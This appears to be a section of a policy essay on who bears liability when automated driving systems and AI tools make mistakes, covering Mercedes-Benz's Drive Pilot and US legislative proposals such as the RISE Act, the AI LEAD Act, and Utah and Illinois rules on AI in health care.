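In late 2023 Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, the first system in the United States that let drivers of private cars take their eyes off the road, as Dnistran notes in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. This is Level 3 automation, in which drivers can look away but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the driver must watch the road throughout.

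Before its automated driving system launched in America, Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by a fault in the system while the system was driving. Drivers remained responsible if they ignored a request to take over or neglected the car. The commitment was limited mainly by where the system worked, which in America was on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in good conditions, at up to 40 miles an hour. In Germany the owner's insurer normally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

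This divides responsibility much more clearly than the arrangement in the *Benavides* case. The driver has to respond to an alert, which most people can do, and the system won't engage where it wasn't designed to work. But no publicly known crash has led a court to test the promise.

Mercedes-Benz has withdrawn the product, at least temporarily. WardsAuto reports that the 2026 S-Class in the United States will instead have an advanced Level 2 system while the company develops a faster Level 3 system. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, attributes the change to costs, limited usefulness and trouble with suppliers.

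Liability may matter for the industry as a whole, though it isn't among those reasons. According to S&P Global, carmakers can sell advanced Level 2 systems without crossing the threshold at which the manufacturer becomes liable. So a carmaker has a reason to sell a system that does nearly all the driving while the customer stays responsible. AI vendors have a similar reason to describe a capable agent as an assistant that its user supervises.

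### Proposals for dividing liability

#### Leaving it with professionals and users

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from many civil suits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product for a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the model's specification and its known limits. The professional would remain responsible for the advice.

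The bill suits the insurance broker whose check costs 50 cents, provided he checks every form. If he is busy and checks only half, he catches 30% of the errors instead of 60%, and the vendor's $1 fix saves $1.75. Because the bill protects the vendor, it would still have little reason to pay for the fix. Trained physicians did worse in the trial after seeing flawed GPT-4o suggestions, which indicates that professionals do miss such errors.

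Under the RISE Act, an injured patient might also have a claim against the doctor alone, even when the model's mistake was hard to detect. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, cites a legal analysis which found that courts still hold clinicians to the existing standard of care, and that relying on an AI's recommendation gives them only limited protection.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) identifies another way clinicians may end up responsible. American law has long let drug companies meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. The same rule makes sense for AI when a doctor stands between it and the patient, but less when the patient asks a chatbot directly. In one study, ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart medicine. Etkin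 and Joralemon argue that ordinary malpractice law may require clinicians to ask whether patients have taken such advice.

Asking a patient takes little time, and a truthful answer may help the doctor prevent a serious injury. But asking can't help someone who takes the drugs before the appointment or has no doctor. The vendor could correct its AI's answer for everyone at once, so a duty on clinicians should supplement the vendor's duty, not replace it.

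The 2025 framework for private governance would instead protect participating developers from claims over users' misuse. In the insurance example, the private overseer could require the $1 fix, so the vendor would buy it even without fear of lawsuits. But an overseer that wants developers to join has a reason not to require much, and the injured user would still not be compensated.

#### Moving it towards vendors

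Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) complains that clinicians face professional liability while AI health companies try to avoid "equivalent accountability", and it supports the medical board's call to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The complaint applies better to Doctronic's free chatbot than to its renewals, for which the company now accepts more liability than most vendors do. Suspending the pilot would have ended one of the few attempts to find out how such an arrangement works.

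The AI LEAD Act, the federal bill that would treat AI systems as products, places responsibility first on the developer. It would also hold deployers liable if they substantially changed a system or misused it. A clinic would therefore be liable for the result if it removed a vendor's safety checks, but mostly not if it used the product as sold. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing how the vendor meant people to use the product, which is hard when the vendor's advertising and usage policy conflict.

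Illinois and Utah divide responsibility for AI in mental health care differently. *Governing AI for Mental Health* explains that Illinois regulates how clinicians use the technology, while Utah regulates the chatbots and holds developers, vendors and deployers accountable. Utah's law, in force since May 2025, gives companies a legal defence if they adopt certain safety practices. Penalties reach $2,500 per violation.

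Such a defence gives a vendor a reason to take precautions before anyone gets hurt, and the vendor doesn't have to guess what a court will later demand. Its value depends on what a vendor must do to qualify. Companies in Utah must describe how licensed professionals took part in developing the chatbot, but the law doesn't define meaningful participation, so a vendor might qualify after a brief consultation.

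Utah officials have asked the state's medical licensing board to help assess four long-term models for overseeing AI in medicine. One would license AI systems somewhat as the state licenses doctors, with a federal evaluation, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. A licence would let the state stop the use of a dangerous system, but it wouldn't compensate patients already harmed, so the state would also have to name a responsible company and require it to carry insurance.
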